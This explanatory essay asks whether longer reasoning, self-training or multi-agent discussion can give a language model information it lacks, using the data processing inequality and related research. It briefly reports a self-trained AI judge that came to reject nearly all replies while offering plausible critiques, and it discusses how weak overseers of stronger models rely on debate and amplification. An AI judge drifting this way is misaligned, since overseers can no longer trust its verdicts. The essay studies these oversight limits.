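# Can thinking longer give a model knowledge it lacks, and what this means for AI oversight

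## The question and the data processing inequality

A language model is a program that takes in some text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. It often answers better when it uses more computation on a question, for instance by writing out pages of reasoning before it answers, or by attempting the question many times. A theorem from information theory, the mathematics of how much one thing reveals about another, seems to limit what this extra work can achieve. This theorem, the data processing inequality, is roughly that no processing of data can add information about whatever the data came from. Some people conclude that a model cannot learn anything new by thinking longer. Whether they are right depends a good deal on why the model lacked the answer.

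### Three ways to lack an answer

Suppose a model has no tools such as web search, a calculator or a way to run code. It has its weights, the billions of numbers that were adjusted in training and stay fixed afterwards, and its prompt, the text it receives. Someone asks it who won a particular seat in the US midterm elections of November 2026, which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and what the prime factors of 55,409,243 are.

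The model can't know who won the election because the vote came six months after its training data stops. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's knowledge cutoff as April 30, 2026. The weights may well hold opinion polls and the results of earlier races, and a good forecaster could work out sensible odds from these. But the winner is absent knowledge, meaning that nothing the model holds settles the answer. Every model has a cutoff. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists January 2026 for Claude Fable 5 and warns that models may lack information about anything later.

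A sentence in the prompt can fill such a gap. The software developer Simon Willison reproduces part of the system prompt (standing instructions a company places before the user's text) for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The excerpt describes a dispute over export controls that arose after the training data ended, and adds that "Claude knows about them only from this notice". The notice changes the answers the model can give without changing its weights.

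The Boardwalk question is difficult for a different reason. The band is Oasis, and many models have that fact in their weights. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to illustrate the "reversal curse", in which a model can correctly answer that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk but still fail when given the club and asked for the band. This is unrecalled knowledge, which the model stores but fails to retrieve. To test whether a model stores a fact, Calderon and colleagues give it the passage in which the fact originally appeared, cut off just before the crucial name, and see whether it can finish the sentence. An ordinary accuracy score would count missing and unrecalled facts as the same error, although they need different fixes.

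The number 55,409,243 is 6,997 times 7,919. A model has probably never seen this number, so it may have no factorization to recall. Yet the prompt contains everything needed to find the answer. Anyone who divides the number by each prime in order will reach 6,997 after about 900 divisions. The factorization is underived knowledge, meaning that it follows from what the model holds but the model has not worked it out. Deriving such knowledge can take more computation than is practical. For example, the digits of a six-hundred-digit number also determine its factors, but trial division would take far too long to find them.

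A model that cannot retrieve a fact may still reconstruct it from other facts. Calderon and colleagues use the category "inference without encoding" for cases where a model seems not to store a fact but answers correctly when it can reason first. They add that some of these correct answers may be educated guesses, and that their test may have missed some facts the model did store. So a right answer after long thought is not enough to tell whether the model remembered, deduced or guessed.

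### What a model does when it thinks longer

A model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again from the lengthened text. Because of this random drawing, called sampling, the same model can give different answers to the same prompt, some right and some wrong. The random numbers behind the draws are unrelated to the subject of the prompt, so they vary the answers but add no evidence about which one is right.

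A chain of thought is the text a model writes for itself before it answers. In the factoring case, it might record which primes the model has already tried. Each token takes a similar amount of computation, so a longer chain means more computation. The model can also store intermediate results in the text and use them in later steps, because the whole text so far is the input to the next step.

Inference means running a trained model, and inference-time compute is the computation used to answer a question this way, whether for longer reasoning, more samples or more calls to the model. Many papers call the deliberate use of it test-time scaling, which *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) defines as improving a fixed model by using more computation at inference rather than in training. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025)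 sorts the methods by where the computation goes. Parallel methods draw many separate answers and combine them, sequential methods extend or revise a single line of reasoning, and internal methods let the model vary how much it computes. Users can increase inference-time compute directly through controls such as GPT-6 Astra's reasoning setting, which runs from "low" to "max".

The people who build these methods mostly have problems like the factoring one in mind. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) describes the usual aim as finding a correct reasoning path rather than drawing on the model's inherent knowledge. None of the methods changes the weights while the model is answering, so without tools, everything the model writes is a function of its weights, its prompt and some random numbers. External information is evidence that is not a function of those three, such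 as a search result or the outcome of an experiment.

What computation can do matters for scalable oversight, the field that deals with supervising AI systems that may be better than their supervisors at the task. The overseer, or judge, is the person or weaker model that must decide whether a stronger model's output is right or good, and several methods rest on the hope that a weak judge can do this with enough computation. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes two of them: amplification, which splits a hard evaluation into simpler parts that people can supervise, and debate, which uses competition between models to bring out what a weaker judge might miss. More computation may be enough if the judge's difficulty is that nobody has worked through the steps. But if the judge lacks a fact, someone has to supply it, and the most likely source may be the model being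 judged. The judge's mistakes can spread, because its verdicts may also serve as a training reward for the stronger model, the setting that *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines. These methods are still mostly confined to research, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such a protocol in production.

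### Entropy and mutual information

Deciding whether computation "adds information" requires a measure of information. The standard measure goes back to Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), which is about sending messages over noisy channels.

Begin with uncertainty. The entropy of an unknown quantity X, written H(X), is the uncertainty of an ideal reasoner who knows only how probable each value of X is. The formula is

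H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)),

where the sum runs over the possible values x and p(x) is the probability of each. The unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a coin with two heads has none. Entropy is also roughly the number of yes-or-no questions that a good player needs, on average, to pin X down.

Chodrow (2019), in *Divergence, Entropy, Information*, explains the next step with a game of guessing the suit of a playing card. The four suits are equally likely, so the player starts with log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty. If the dealer reveals that the card is red, two suits remain and the uncertainty falls to one bit. What remains after learning Y, averaged over the values that Y might take, is the conditional entropy H(X|Y). The drop is the mutual information:

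I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

The colour of the card therefore carries one bit about its suit. Its face value carries zero bits, because every value is equally common in every suit.

The averaging matters because a single observation can leave a reasoner less certain than before. For example, two fair coins are tossed, and X is whether at least one shows heads. This has a probability of 3/4, so the entropy of X is about 0.81 bits. If the first coin is tails, X depends entirely on the second coin and the entropy rises to 1 bit. If the first coin is heads, X is certain and the entropy falls to zero. The average remaining entropy is 0.5 bits, so looking at the first coin gives about 0.31 bits of information about X on average.

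These definitions assume a reasoner that knows all the relevant probabilities and has unlimited computation to draw conclusions from them. Given 55,409,243, it has no uncertainty about the factors, because the number determines them. A person with a pencil or a language model has limited computation and can still be uncertain about the factors after seeing the number. Measures of usable information were made for such reasoners and count only the information they can extract.

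### The inequality and its proof

Suppose a witness writes down how a coin landed, and a clerk who never saw the coin copies the note. Call the coin's result X, the note Y and the copy Z. These form a Markov chain, written X → Y → Z, which means that Z depends on X only through Y. Someone who already has the note learns nothing more about the coin from the copy. Xie, in lecture slides for a course at Duke University, describes this condition as the past and future being independent given the present.

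The data processing inequality states that whenever X → Y → Z is a Markov chain,

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

The clerk's copy cannot contain more information about the coin than the witness's note does. Xie puts it this way: "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference".

The proof needs one more quantity. Let I(X;Y|Z) be the information that Y adds about X for someone who already has Z; in symbols, H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z). It is never negative, because on average an extra observation cannot make an ideal reasoner less certain. Now consider someone who learns both Y and Z. The total gain is the same in either order, which is the chain rule for mutual information:

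I(X;Y,Z) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z)

I(X;Y,Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y)

In a Markov chain, the last term, I(X;Z|Y), is zero because the copy adds no information about X once you have the note. Both lines give the same total, so I(X;Y) must equal I(X;Z) plus the remaining term, I(X;Y|Z). That term is never negative, so the copy can't carry more information about the coin than the note does.

The argument holds however able the clerk is and however long the clerk takes to get from Y to Z. The clerk may also toss coins, provided that the coins give no information about X beyond what Y already gives. The two sides are equal when I(X;Y|Z) is zero, which means that the processing has lost no information about X. Chodrow points out that processing is still useful, since it can make a calculation tractable or reduce the effect of noise.

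Some numbers help. Let the coin be fair and let the witness be wrong 10% of the time. The note then leaves an uncertainty of

0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.47 bits,

so I(X;Y) ≈ 0.53 bits. If the clerk also miscopies 10% of the time, the copy is wrong about the coin when exactly one of the two has erred, which happens with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. The same calculation with 0.18 in place of 0.1 gives I(X;Z) ≈ 0.32 bits. A third copyist, as careless as the others, would bring it down to about 0.20.

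More effort can undo some of this loss. If a thousand clerks copy the same note, each making independent mistakes, the majority version will almost certainly match the note, and the information about the coin rises from 0.32 to almost 0.53 bits. Even a million clerks couldn't raise it above 0.53, because copying the note more times doesn't correct the witness's mistakes. If the witness wrote "heads" when the coin showed tails, the majority version will be "heads" too.

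If a second witness also saw the coin and is also wrong 10% of the time, independently of the first, the two notes together carry about 0.74 bits. The inequality still holds, but the first note no longer sets the limit, because the second note came from the coin and not from the first note. So before applying the theorem, one has to ask whether anything in the process had fresh access to X.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) applies the inequality to a language model in this way. The model computes an internal state from its input and then produces an answer from that state, possibly using independent randomness. The answer therefore carries no more information about the truth than the internal state does, and the state no more than the input. For a question like the one about Oasis, the input includes the weights as well as the prompt, because training put facts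 into the weights. The model computes its chain of thought from the weights and the prompt, so the chain, like the clerk's copies, can't carry more information about the truth than they do, however long it runs.

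## The argument that a model cannot think its way to new information

The data processing inequality seems to settle the matter for a model that works without tools. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. The model's answer depends only on its weights, its prompt and some random numbers.
2. The answer therefore cannot carry more information about the truth than the weights and the prompt do.
3. To know something about the truth is to have information about it, in the sense of mutual information.
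4. So a model that thinks for longer ends up knowing no more than it did at the start.

The claim that a model's answer depends only on its weights, the prompt and random numbers holds when the model works alone and without tools. It fails when the model runs a search or when a user reads a draft and replies that the draft is wrong, because the search results and the reply are both new evidence.

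The inequality itself limits the answer's information. It assumes that the random numbers have nothing to do with the truth, which is safe, and that an ideal reasoner could be uncertain about the truth. The second assumption fits the winner of an election but not the prime factors of 55,409,243, because the prompt already determines those factors and the limit is as high as it could be.

The argument goes wrong mainly by treating knowledge as mutual information, which assumes unlimited computation. By that standard, a model already "knows" everything that follows from its weights and prompt, including the factors of a six-hundred-digit number in the prompt, so thinking cannot add to what it knows. In the ordinary sense, the model doesn't know those factors. The argument's premises use the ideal sense of "know", but readers can easily take its conclusion in the ordinary sense.

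The conclusion fails even if we apply Shannon's measure to the model's answers. Suppose an examiner asks many yes-or-no questions about the factors of large numbers, and the correct answer to half of them is yes. Each prompt determines the correct answer, so it carries one bit of information about that answer. If a model replies at once and is right 60% of the time, each of its answers carries about 0.03 bits of that information. If the same model works through the divisions and is always right, each answer carries the full bit. The inequality permits this increase because the model computes both answers from the prompt, which stays available at every step, rather than computing the long answer from the short one.

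So the argument is right about the election but wrong about the factoring problem. Published versions of it are about models that train on their own output, pass messages to each other, or discuss a question among themselves.

### Models that train on their own output

Training on its own output changes a model's weights, so one might hope that a model could learn in this way what it could not get by thinking with fixed weights. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, prove a limit for the case where the loop is closed, meaning that the model generates, judges and learns from its output with no external information. Let Pₜ be the weights in round t, and let X be the capability that the training aims at. The model generates data Qₜ, and training turns Pₜ and Qₜ into new weights Pₜ₊₁. If neither step uses any evidence about X beyond what Pₜ holds, the process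 is a Markov chain,

X → Pₜ → (Pₜ, Qₜ) → Pₜ₊₁,

and so

I(X;Pₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X;Pₜ,Qₜ) = I(X;Pₜ).

The equality on the right holds because the generated data are a function of the weights and unrelated noise. Wang and colleagues call this result Generative Containment. It holds for every way of generating the data and every training algorithm, but they note that it does not describe how the model uses its fixed amount of information or when that information runs out.

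It is also unclear what X is, because a capability is not a random quantity like the toss of a coin. If the capability is mathematics, X might be the correct answers to a set of problems. But an ideal reasoner who knows the axioms has no uncertainty about those answers, so the inequality becomes 0 ≤ 0 however the model's scores change.

Wang and colleagues also ran a 15-round loop in which one copy of a small Qwen3 model wrote mathematics questions and another solved them. Accuracy on unseen problems peaked in the fourth round and later fell. The researchers checked the answers against known correct ones, so the loop was not closed and the result neither confirms nor refutes the theorem.

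Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, derive the same inequality and ask what could lift the limit. Since random sampling can't do it, the loop needs some further signal S, such as the result of running a program. If Zₜ is the model in round t, then

I(X;Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X;Zₜ) + I(X;S|Zₜ).

The last term is the information the signal adds about X, given the current model. Li and colleagues include frozen judges, which stay fixed while the model trains, among the possible signals. If the frozen judge is an early copy of the same model, it can restore information that later versions have lost, but it cannot raise the total above what the early copy had.

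They also describe a judge that was not frozen, a model that learned to decide whether a chatbot's replies met a user's requirements, such as being concise. In one variant, it had to infer the requirements from the conversation, and it trained repeatedly on its own earlier verdicts. The replies stayed the same throughout, but the judge accepted fewer of them each round until it rejected nearly all of them, though each critique looked plausible. The account comes from unfinished work and has no figures, but it is a warning for anyone who plans to let an AI judge train itself.

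Li and colleagues say this drift toward harshness is precisely what their inequality predicts, but that claim goes too far. The inequality rules out a gain in information about what users want. It doesn't imply a loss, or that the judge will become harsher. A judge whose standards stayed the same or became steadily more lenient would also satisfy it.

Closed loops tend to get worse partly because each generation learns from a limited sample. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, work through a simple case. A successor that imitates its predecessor perfectly is a copy, so imitation alone produces no improvement. If the successor instead matches a finite sample of N outputs, rare outputs are sometimes missing from the sample and never return. Each generation loses on average a fraction 1/N of the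 remaining diversity, measured as the chance that two random outputs differ. With 100 samples per generation, about 63% of the original diversity is gone after 100 generations. Chen (2025), in *Entropy-Reservoir Bregman Projection*, observed this kind of narrowing when distilgpt2, a small language model, trained repeatedly on its own text. Mixing one part real data with nine parts of the model's own text kept the variety high.

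Zenil and colleagues are well-known sceptics of machines that improve themselves without limit, and they claim in their paper's subtitle that such self-improvement is not near. Yet in the current version they describe their thesis, that matching its own output does not by itself make a model better, as "narrower than a universal impossibility theorem". They also no longer require outside data to make up some minimum share of every generation. In their model, outside shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on eventually remove all of the initial error, even though the share shrinks towards zero, while shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on leave half of it permanently.

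They also accept that correction can come in forms other than data. A proof checker can reject an invalid proof however confident the model is, an experiment can fail, and the rules of chess determine who won a game that a program played against itself. A system may therefore generate nearly all of its own training material and still improve.

A proof checker is an odd item on that list, because its verdict follows from the axioms and the proof. An ideal reasoner could predict the verdict and would gain no information from it in Shannon's sense. Even an ideal reasoner may be unsure how an experiment will turn out. The checker helps because real models can't always tell whether a proof is valid, so its verdicts count as new information only for reasoners that aren't ideal.

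### Messages between agents

Many AI systems divide a question among several calls to a model, known as agents, which send each other messages. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, use the inequality to argue that dividing the work this way can lose information but never add any. Let Y be the right answer, C everything in a single model's context, and M the messages the agents compute from C. Then Y → C → M is a Markov chain, so I(Y;M) ≤ I(Y;C).

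They also prove that the lowest error rate achievable from the full context is no higher than the lowest achievable from the messages. Someone with the full context can write the messages as the agents would, then apply the best possible method of answering from them, with the same chance of a mistake. The proof is correct, but it compares the best possible readers, and a real model may be far from the best possible reader of a long context.

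Tran and Kiela then compared real systems. They used questions from two sets, FRAMES and MuSiQue, that require several facts about the world in combination. The models were Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. Each system had the same limit on its total number of thinking tokens, which the agents had to share. In the sequential design, a planner splits the question into steps, workers take the steps in order, and a last call combines the results. In the design that Tran and Kiela call debate, two agents answer, criticise each other's answers and leave the final answer to another call. This is better described as a multi-agent discussion, since nobody has to defend an assigned side. The average accuracies were:

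| Limit on thinking tokens | Single model | Sequential agents | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

At limits of 500 tokens and above, the single model had the best average of the three, although its lead over discussion was small at 10,000. But with Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, discussion beat the single model by three to five points at each of these limits. Models could also use fewer tokens than the limit allowed, and Tran and Kiela warn that their counts of Gemini's thinking tokens are approximate.

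The proof also applies at the 100-token limit, where the single model scores about eight points below discussion, so the inequality can't explain the ranking. Tran and Kiela say that neither kind of system reasons usefully at this limit, so the ranking there may reflect little more than how many calls each system makes.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1,000 tokens, both the single model and the sequential agents failed on 61% of the MuSiQue questions. The right answer appeared in the reasoning in only about 3% of those failures. For most of the hard questions, neither arrangement produced the needed fact, whether because the model lacked it or because it failed to recall it.

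Tran and Kiela's theory allows for one exception. Models do not use every part of a long text equally well, and if a single model in effect reads a damaged version of the context, the inequality no longer guarantees that it can match agents whose messages come from the intact version. They tested this by corrupting the text given to Qwen3-30B. When they masked 30% of the tokens or replaced them with random ones, the single model stayed ahead of the sequential agents, but at 70% the agents did better. Deleting tokens or adding irrelevant sentences did not put the agents ahead.

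This experiment differs from the exception in the theory, however, because the text was corrupted before either system read it. The agents' messages were also computed from the damaged text, so by Tran and Kiela's own proof an ideal reader of that text would do at least as well as the agents. The agents therefore won by making better use of the same evidence, not by having more information.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) draws this distinction in *PACE*, a method for making such comparisons fair. If all agents start with the same evidence, exchanging messages can't add to it. But a model with limited computation does better when it works longer on the same evidence, and exchanging messages is one way to do that. The inequality therefore doesn't determine whether discussion is better or worse than other uses of the same number of tokens.

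Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also recalculated Tran and Kiela's results. Averaged over all limits, the sequential and discussion systems trail the single model by 0.7 points. Without the sequential design, which is arguably one line of reasoning cut into pieces, discussion leads by 0.2 points. That lead comes entirely from the 100-token limit, and at the higher limits discussion trails by an average of 1.4 points.

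Agents that start with different evidence can gain information from each other's messages, but only if they share that evidence. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with puzzles about choosing among four candidates. All five agents saw shared evidence that favoured a wrong candidate, and each privately saw part of the remaining evidence, which favoured the right one. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters chose correctly 92.5% of the time when it had all the evidence. Five copies that had to pool their evidence through discussion chose correctly 18.2% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. Every copy mentioned all of its private evidence in only 6% of the puzzles.

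### Discussion among copies of one model

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) reach a more pessimistic conclusion about discussion. They study copies of one model that answer a question, then read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Unlike debate used for oversight, this setup has no weaker judge to persuade.

The mathematical model works like drawing balls from an urn. Each copy has an urn containing balls of a different colour for each possible answer, and it answers by drawing a ball at random. After each round, it adds one ball for every answer it has seen, including its own. Suppose five copies each start with six balls of the right colour and four of the wrong one. On average, three of the five answers are right, so each urn gains three right balls and two wrong ones. The share of right balls is then 9 out of 15, which is still 60%. The share may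 rise or fall in a particular discussion, but its expected value stays the same, which makes it what mathematicians call a martingale.

The result assumes that the average belief among the copies that influence an agent equals the agent's own belief. This symmetry is reasonable for identical copies with the same prompt. But the urn model also makes a stronger assumption, that copies count answers and ignore the reasons for them, so a valid proof and a wild guess get the same weight. Discussion is unlikely to improve the copies' judgement if none of them evaluates the arguments.

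The data processing inequality implies none of this, since it would allow the copies to become more accurate. Voting does make them more accurate in the same model, without any external information. If there are two possible answers and each copy is right 60% of the time, a majority of five copies is right 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 copies about 98%. This works only if the right answer is the most likely one. If the copies lean towards a wrong answer, adding votes makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

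Choi and colleagues compared voting and discussion among five copies of a model on seven sets of questions. For Qwen2.5-7B, a single copy averaged 72.1% accuracy, the best form of discussion reached 73.8%, and a simple vote on the first answers reached 76.9%. For Llama 3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. The average accuracy of the individual copies stayed roughly flat across rounds of discussion, as the theory predicts.

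A vote among copies of a model can be much less accurate after they discuss the question than before. On simple arithmetic, Qwen's first answers gave a correct majority 99% of the time, compared with 76% after two rounds of discussion and 67% after three. One likely reason is that the copies imitate each other, so their mistakes are no longer independent. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula by which five answers with a correlation of 0.5 count as only about 1.7 independent ones in a vote.

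Choi and colleagues also tried breaking the symmetry by making any copy that gives the right answer keep it for the rest of the discussion. On formal logic questions, this raised Qwen's accuracy after five rounds from 50% to 68%. The method needs someone who already knows the right answers, so it is a demonstration rather than a usable technique.

Two 2026 papers look for a substitute for the answer key. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have each copy state its confidence from 0 to 10 along with its answer. In the urns, a confident answer adds more balls than a hesitant one. If confident answers are more often right, the expected share of balls for the right answer now rises from round to round. Models tend to be overconfident, so Zhu and colleagues trained theirs to report confidence accurately and to consider the confidence of others.

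Across two models and eight sets of questions, the change relative to voting ranged from a loss of 0.1 points to a gain of 6.2. The largest gain was on GPQA, a set of hard science questions not used in training, where Llama rose from 29.0% with voting to 35.2%. Confidence may explain little of this gain, because another version of the model scored 35.0% after learning to pick the best answer from a diverse set without any reward for accurate confidence.

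Liu and colleagues add a term for what they call private critique, an agent's own assessment of the answers it has read. If the critique favours the right answer more than the agent's existing belief does, the expected belief in that answer rises. Otherwise it stays constant, as in the original theory. To improve the critique, they had a model read two of its own attempts at a problem, preferably with different answers, and rewarded it for getting the final answer right.

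One round of discussion among five copies of Qwen3-8B scored 0.6 points lower than voting after ordinary training and 4.9 points higher after the new training, averaged over four sets of mathematics problems. The paper's theory also predicts that each further round adds less, and in most of its tests accuracy rose at first and then declined.

Both methods depend on known correct answers during training, so external information did reach the weights then, but none reaches the models during the discussion. The copies do better than a vote by using something their weights already contain, such as a rough ability to tell a sound solution from a faulty one. This is compatible with the data processing inequality, but it contradicts the idea that models can gain nothing by talking to themselves.

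### How far a model is from the limit

The argument holds only as a limit on what an ideal reasoner could infer about the outside world from a model's weights and prompt. No chain of thought, vote or discussion can raise that limit. In the election example, thinking can improve the model's forecast, but not beyond the best one its evidence supports.

The limit does not show how close a real model comes to it. Zenil and colleagues illustrate the difference with a list that contains a single 1 among zeros. If the list has 1,024 entries and the 1 is equally likely to be anywhere, the full list carries 10 bits of information about its position. On average, a reader gains only 0.01 bits by checking one entry and 5.5 bits by checking half of them. Checking them all yields 10 bits. The reader learns more by looking for longer, even though the list and the 10-bit limit stay the same.

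## Deduction: what a limited reasoner gains from computing

The question of what computation adds is much older than language models. In *Information, Processes and Games*, Abramsky (2016) asks, "Why do we compute?" The natural answer is that we want information we did not have before. But the input and the rules of the computation already imply the output, so it is hard to see how the output could give us new information. A physicist once challenged Abramsky, a computer scientist, to explain how information could increase in a computation when Shannon's theory rules it out. Abramsky admits he had no very convincing answer at the time.

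He later answered, in part, that computation makes information explicit and discards most of the input, "getting rid of the hay-stack, leaving only the needle". What counts as a gain also depends on the user. Going from 3 × 5 to 15 is a gain for someone who wants the product, while going from 15 to 3 × 5 is a gain for someone who wants the prime factors. Shannon's measure does not capture this difference, because each expression determines the other.

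For any mathematical truth, the data processing inequality reduces to 0 ≤ 0, as it did for a model that trains itself in mathematics. An ideal reasoner asked whether 6,997 is prime gives "yes" a probability of 1, so the entropy of the answer is 1 × log₂(1/1) = 0 bits. A textbook with a full proof therefore carries no information about the answer, whether a student understands the proof, misreads it or never opens the book. So the inequality can't show that the student learns nothing, or that a model learns nothing by working out the answer.

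### The scandal of deduction

Philosophers met the same difficulty in logic. In the theory of semantic information that Rudolf Carnap and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel developed in the 1950s, a statement P carries log₂(1/Pr(P)) bits, where Pr(P) is its probability before any evidence. A statement is informative to the extent that it rules out ways the world might be. "The card is red" rules out half the pack and carries one bit, while "the card is red or it isn't" rules out nothing and carries zero bits. A conclusion follows from some premises exactly when "if the premises are true, so is the conclusion" also rules out nothing. A valid conclusion therefore never rules out anything the premises left open.

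D'Agostino (2017) quotes a paradox from the philosophers Cohen and Nagel. An inference is valid only if the premises contain its conclusion, and useful only if the conclusion is new, so no inference can be both valid and useful. Jaakko Hintikka called this problem a "scandal of deduction". *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction* (D'Agostino and Floridi, 2008) quotes a passage in which he imagines a clever first-year student who hears that logic has no factual content and asks, "in what other sense, then, does deductive reasoning give us new information?" Hintikka thought there obviously was such a sense, since logic and mathematics would otherwise have no point.

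Carl Hempel and Ludwig Wittgenstein had tried to explain the problem away. Hempel held that a theorem can be psychologically new to us but adds nothing objective to the axioms. Wittgenstein held that in a suitable notation anyone could see by inspection what follows from what. A truth table is such a notation for statements built with "and", "or" and "not", but it needs a row for every combination of true and false. For 100 basic statements, that means 2¹⁰⁰ rows, or about 10³⁰, which is too many for anyone to inspect.

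Hintikka (2005) summarizes his solution in *Complexity of information extraction in logical semantics*. A statement can rule out possibilities that still appear open until reasoning eliminates them. Surface information is a measure that counts these apparent possibilities, while depth information leaves them out. Deduction can increase surface information but not depth information, which is the same as Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measure.

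In a Sudoku puzzle, for example, the printed digits and the rules allow only one completed grid, so the depth information is complete before the player starts. The player may still see four digits that could go in an empty cell, and has to work through the puzzle to find that three of them are already ruled out.

Strictly, though, Hintikka's original theory doesn't cover Sudoku. It concerns logic that can talk about "all" and "some" individuals. No mechanical procedure can decide in every case what follows in this logic, so nobody could compute how much depth information they had, and Hintikka called such measures "well-nigh absurd". The simpler logic of truth tables does have such a procedure, and in his theory its surface and depth information are equal. A Sudoku grid is finite, so its rules can be written in truth-table logic, and solving it would count as learning nothing. His 2005 summary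 points to a better measure for such cases, the difficulty of eliminating the apparent possibilities.

D'Agostino and Floridi use Hintikka's own complaint against this part of his theory, arguing that a procedure that would take longer than anyone has is almost as useless as no procedure. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that deciding whether a statement is true in every row of its truth table is at least as hard as a large class of famously difficult problems, and most experts believe no fast method exists.

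D'Agostino and Floridi instead grade deductions by how much "virtual information" they need, meaning assumptions that the premises do not contain and that the reasoner makes only temporarily. A Sudoku player uses virtual information when pencilling in a 7 to see whether it leads to a contradiction, but not when writing a 7 because the other eight digits are impossible. Deductions without virtual information are fast to check, and D'Agostino and Floridi treat only these as uninformative. Each further level of assumptions within assumptions lets the reasoner reach more conclusions but takes more computation, and the levels together cover the whole logic of truth tables. D'Agostino and Larese (2023) have since proposed a similar scheme for logic with "all" and "some".

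### Knowing everything that follows

The same idealisation appears in formal theories of knowledge. In the usual version, an agent knows a statement if it is true in every possible world the agent can't rule out. Halpern and Pucella point out in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* that such agents know every logical truth and everything that follows from what they know. One remedy they examine is to admit impossible worlds, such as one where 1,591 is prime. Another is to credit an agent only with what its own algorithm can work out.

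Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, develops an algorithmic account of knowledge that allows for "people learning new things without leaving their armchairs". His main example comes from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Most people can confirm that 43 × 37 = 1,591, perhaps by computing 40² − 3². Far fewer can name the prime factors of 1,591, although the answer is the same fact. If knowledge is a list of facts, it is unclear whether this one belongs on the list for someone who can do the multiplication but not the factoring.

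Aaronson suggests that knowing often means having a method that answers a whole family of questions in a reasonable time. Complexity theorists usually call a method efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Multiplying two n-digit numbers the way children learn to takes about n² steps. The published methods for factoring an n-digit number on ordinary computers take a number of steps that grows faster than any fixed power of n. In Aaronson's sense, then, a person can know how to multiply without knowing how to factor.

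Someone who can combine any computations they can do, and then combine the results, need not be able to compute everything. Alan Cobham found this in 1965. He began with simple operations such as addition and multiplication, and allowed people to chain them together and repeat them within limits. The functions built this way are exactly those that a computer can calculate in polynomial time. So a theory can credit an agent with every consequence of Cobham's rules without bringing back omniscience.

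Aaronson acknowledges gaps in this answer. An agent that already has every efficient method seems to have no new methods to learn, unless it can have a method without realising its purpose. It is also unclear which family a question belongs to. Deciding whether a large number has factors is hard for people in general, but anyone can see that 432,150 does because it ends in zero. And perfect play on an ordinary chessboard might take around 10⁶⁰ steps, yet it counts as efficient in the theory because that number is fixed. Aaronson concludes that complexity theory has "not yet come close" to solving the problem of logical omniscience, except in the limit as questions grow longer.

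The chess example matters most for a language model, because a model answers specific questions within a specific token budget. Whether it can factor 55,409,243 in 10,000 tokens depends on how many steps it takes to factor that number, which growth rates don't determine.

### Usable information

Shannon's definition can be adapted to a reasoner with limits. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, do this by fixing a set V of predictors that the reasoner is able to use. Let X again be the unknown and Y the data. A predictor f in V looks at the data y and gives each possible value x a probability, f\[y](x). The remaining uncertainty is that of the best predictor in the set:

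H_V(X|Y) = the lowest average of log₂(1/f\[Y](X)) that any f in V can reach.

Write H_V(X|∅) for the same quantity when the predictor sees no data. The usable information, which Xu and colleagues call predictive V-information, is the difference:

I_V(Y→X) = H_V(X|∅) − H_V(X|Y).

If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. Xu and colleagues also require that a reasoner can always ignore the data, so usable information is never negative.

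A small example shows how processing can raise usable information. Two fair coins are tossed, and X is whether they match. The data Y are the two results in order, so the mutual information between X and Y is one bit. If the predictors in V can read only the first entry, the usable information is zero, because the first result alone doesn't help predict whether the coins match. If someone with access to both results replaces the first entry with "same" or "different", the usable information rises to one bit, while the mutual information stays at one bit.

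Xu and colleagues use the example of an intercepted message encrypted with RSA, a cipher whose public key contains the product of two large secret primes. Let X be whether the message orders an attack, with both possibilities equally likely. Anyone who could factor that product could decrypt the message, so an ideal reasoner gets the full bit of information about X from the encrypted text Y and the key. Let V be a set of predictors that can read English but can't decrypt. Given the encrypted text, they do no better than chance, so I_V(Y→X) is about zero. Now let t be decryption, so that t(Y) is the plain text. If the best predictor in V then judges correctly 90% of the time, it has 0.47 bits of uncertainty left, and I_V(t(Y)→X) is about 0.53 bits. A perfect reader would get the whole bit. Decryption doesn't increase the mutual information, which was already at its maximum.

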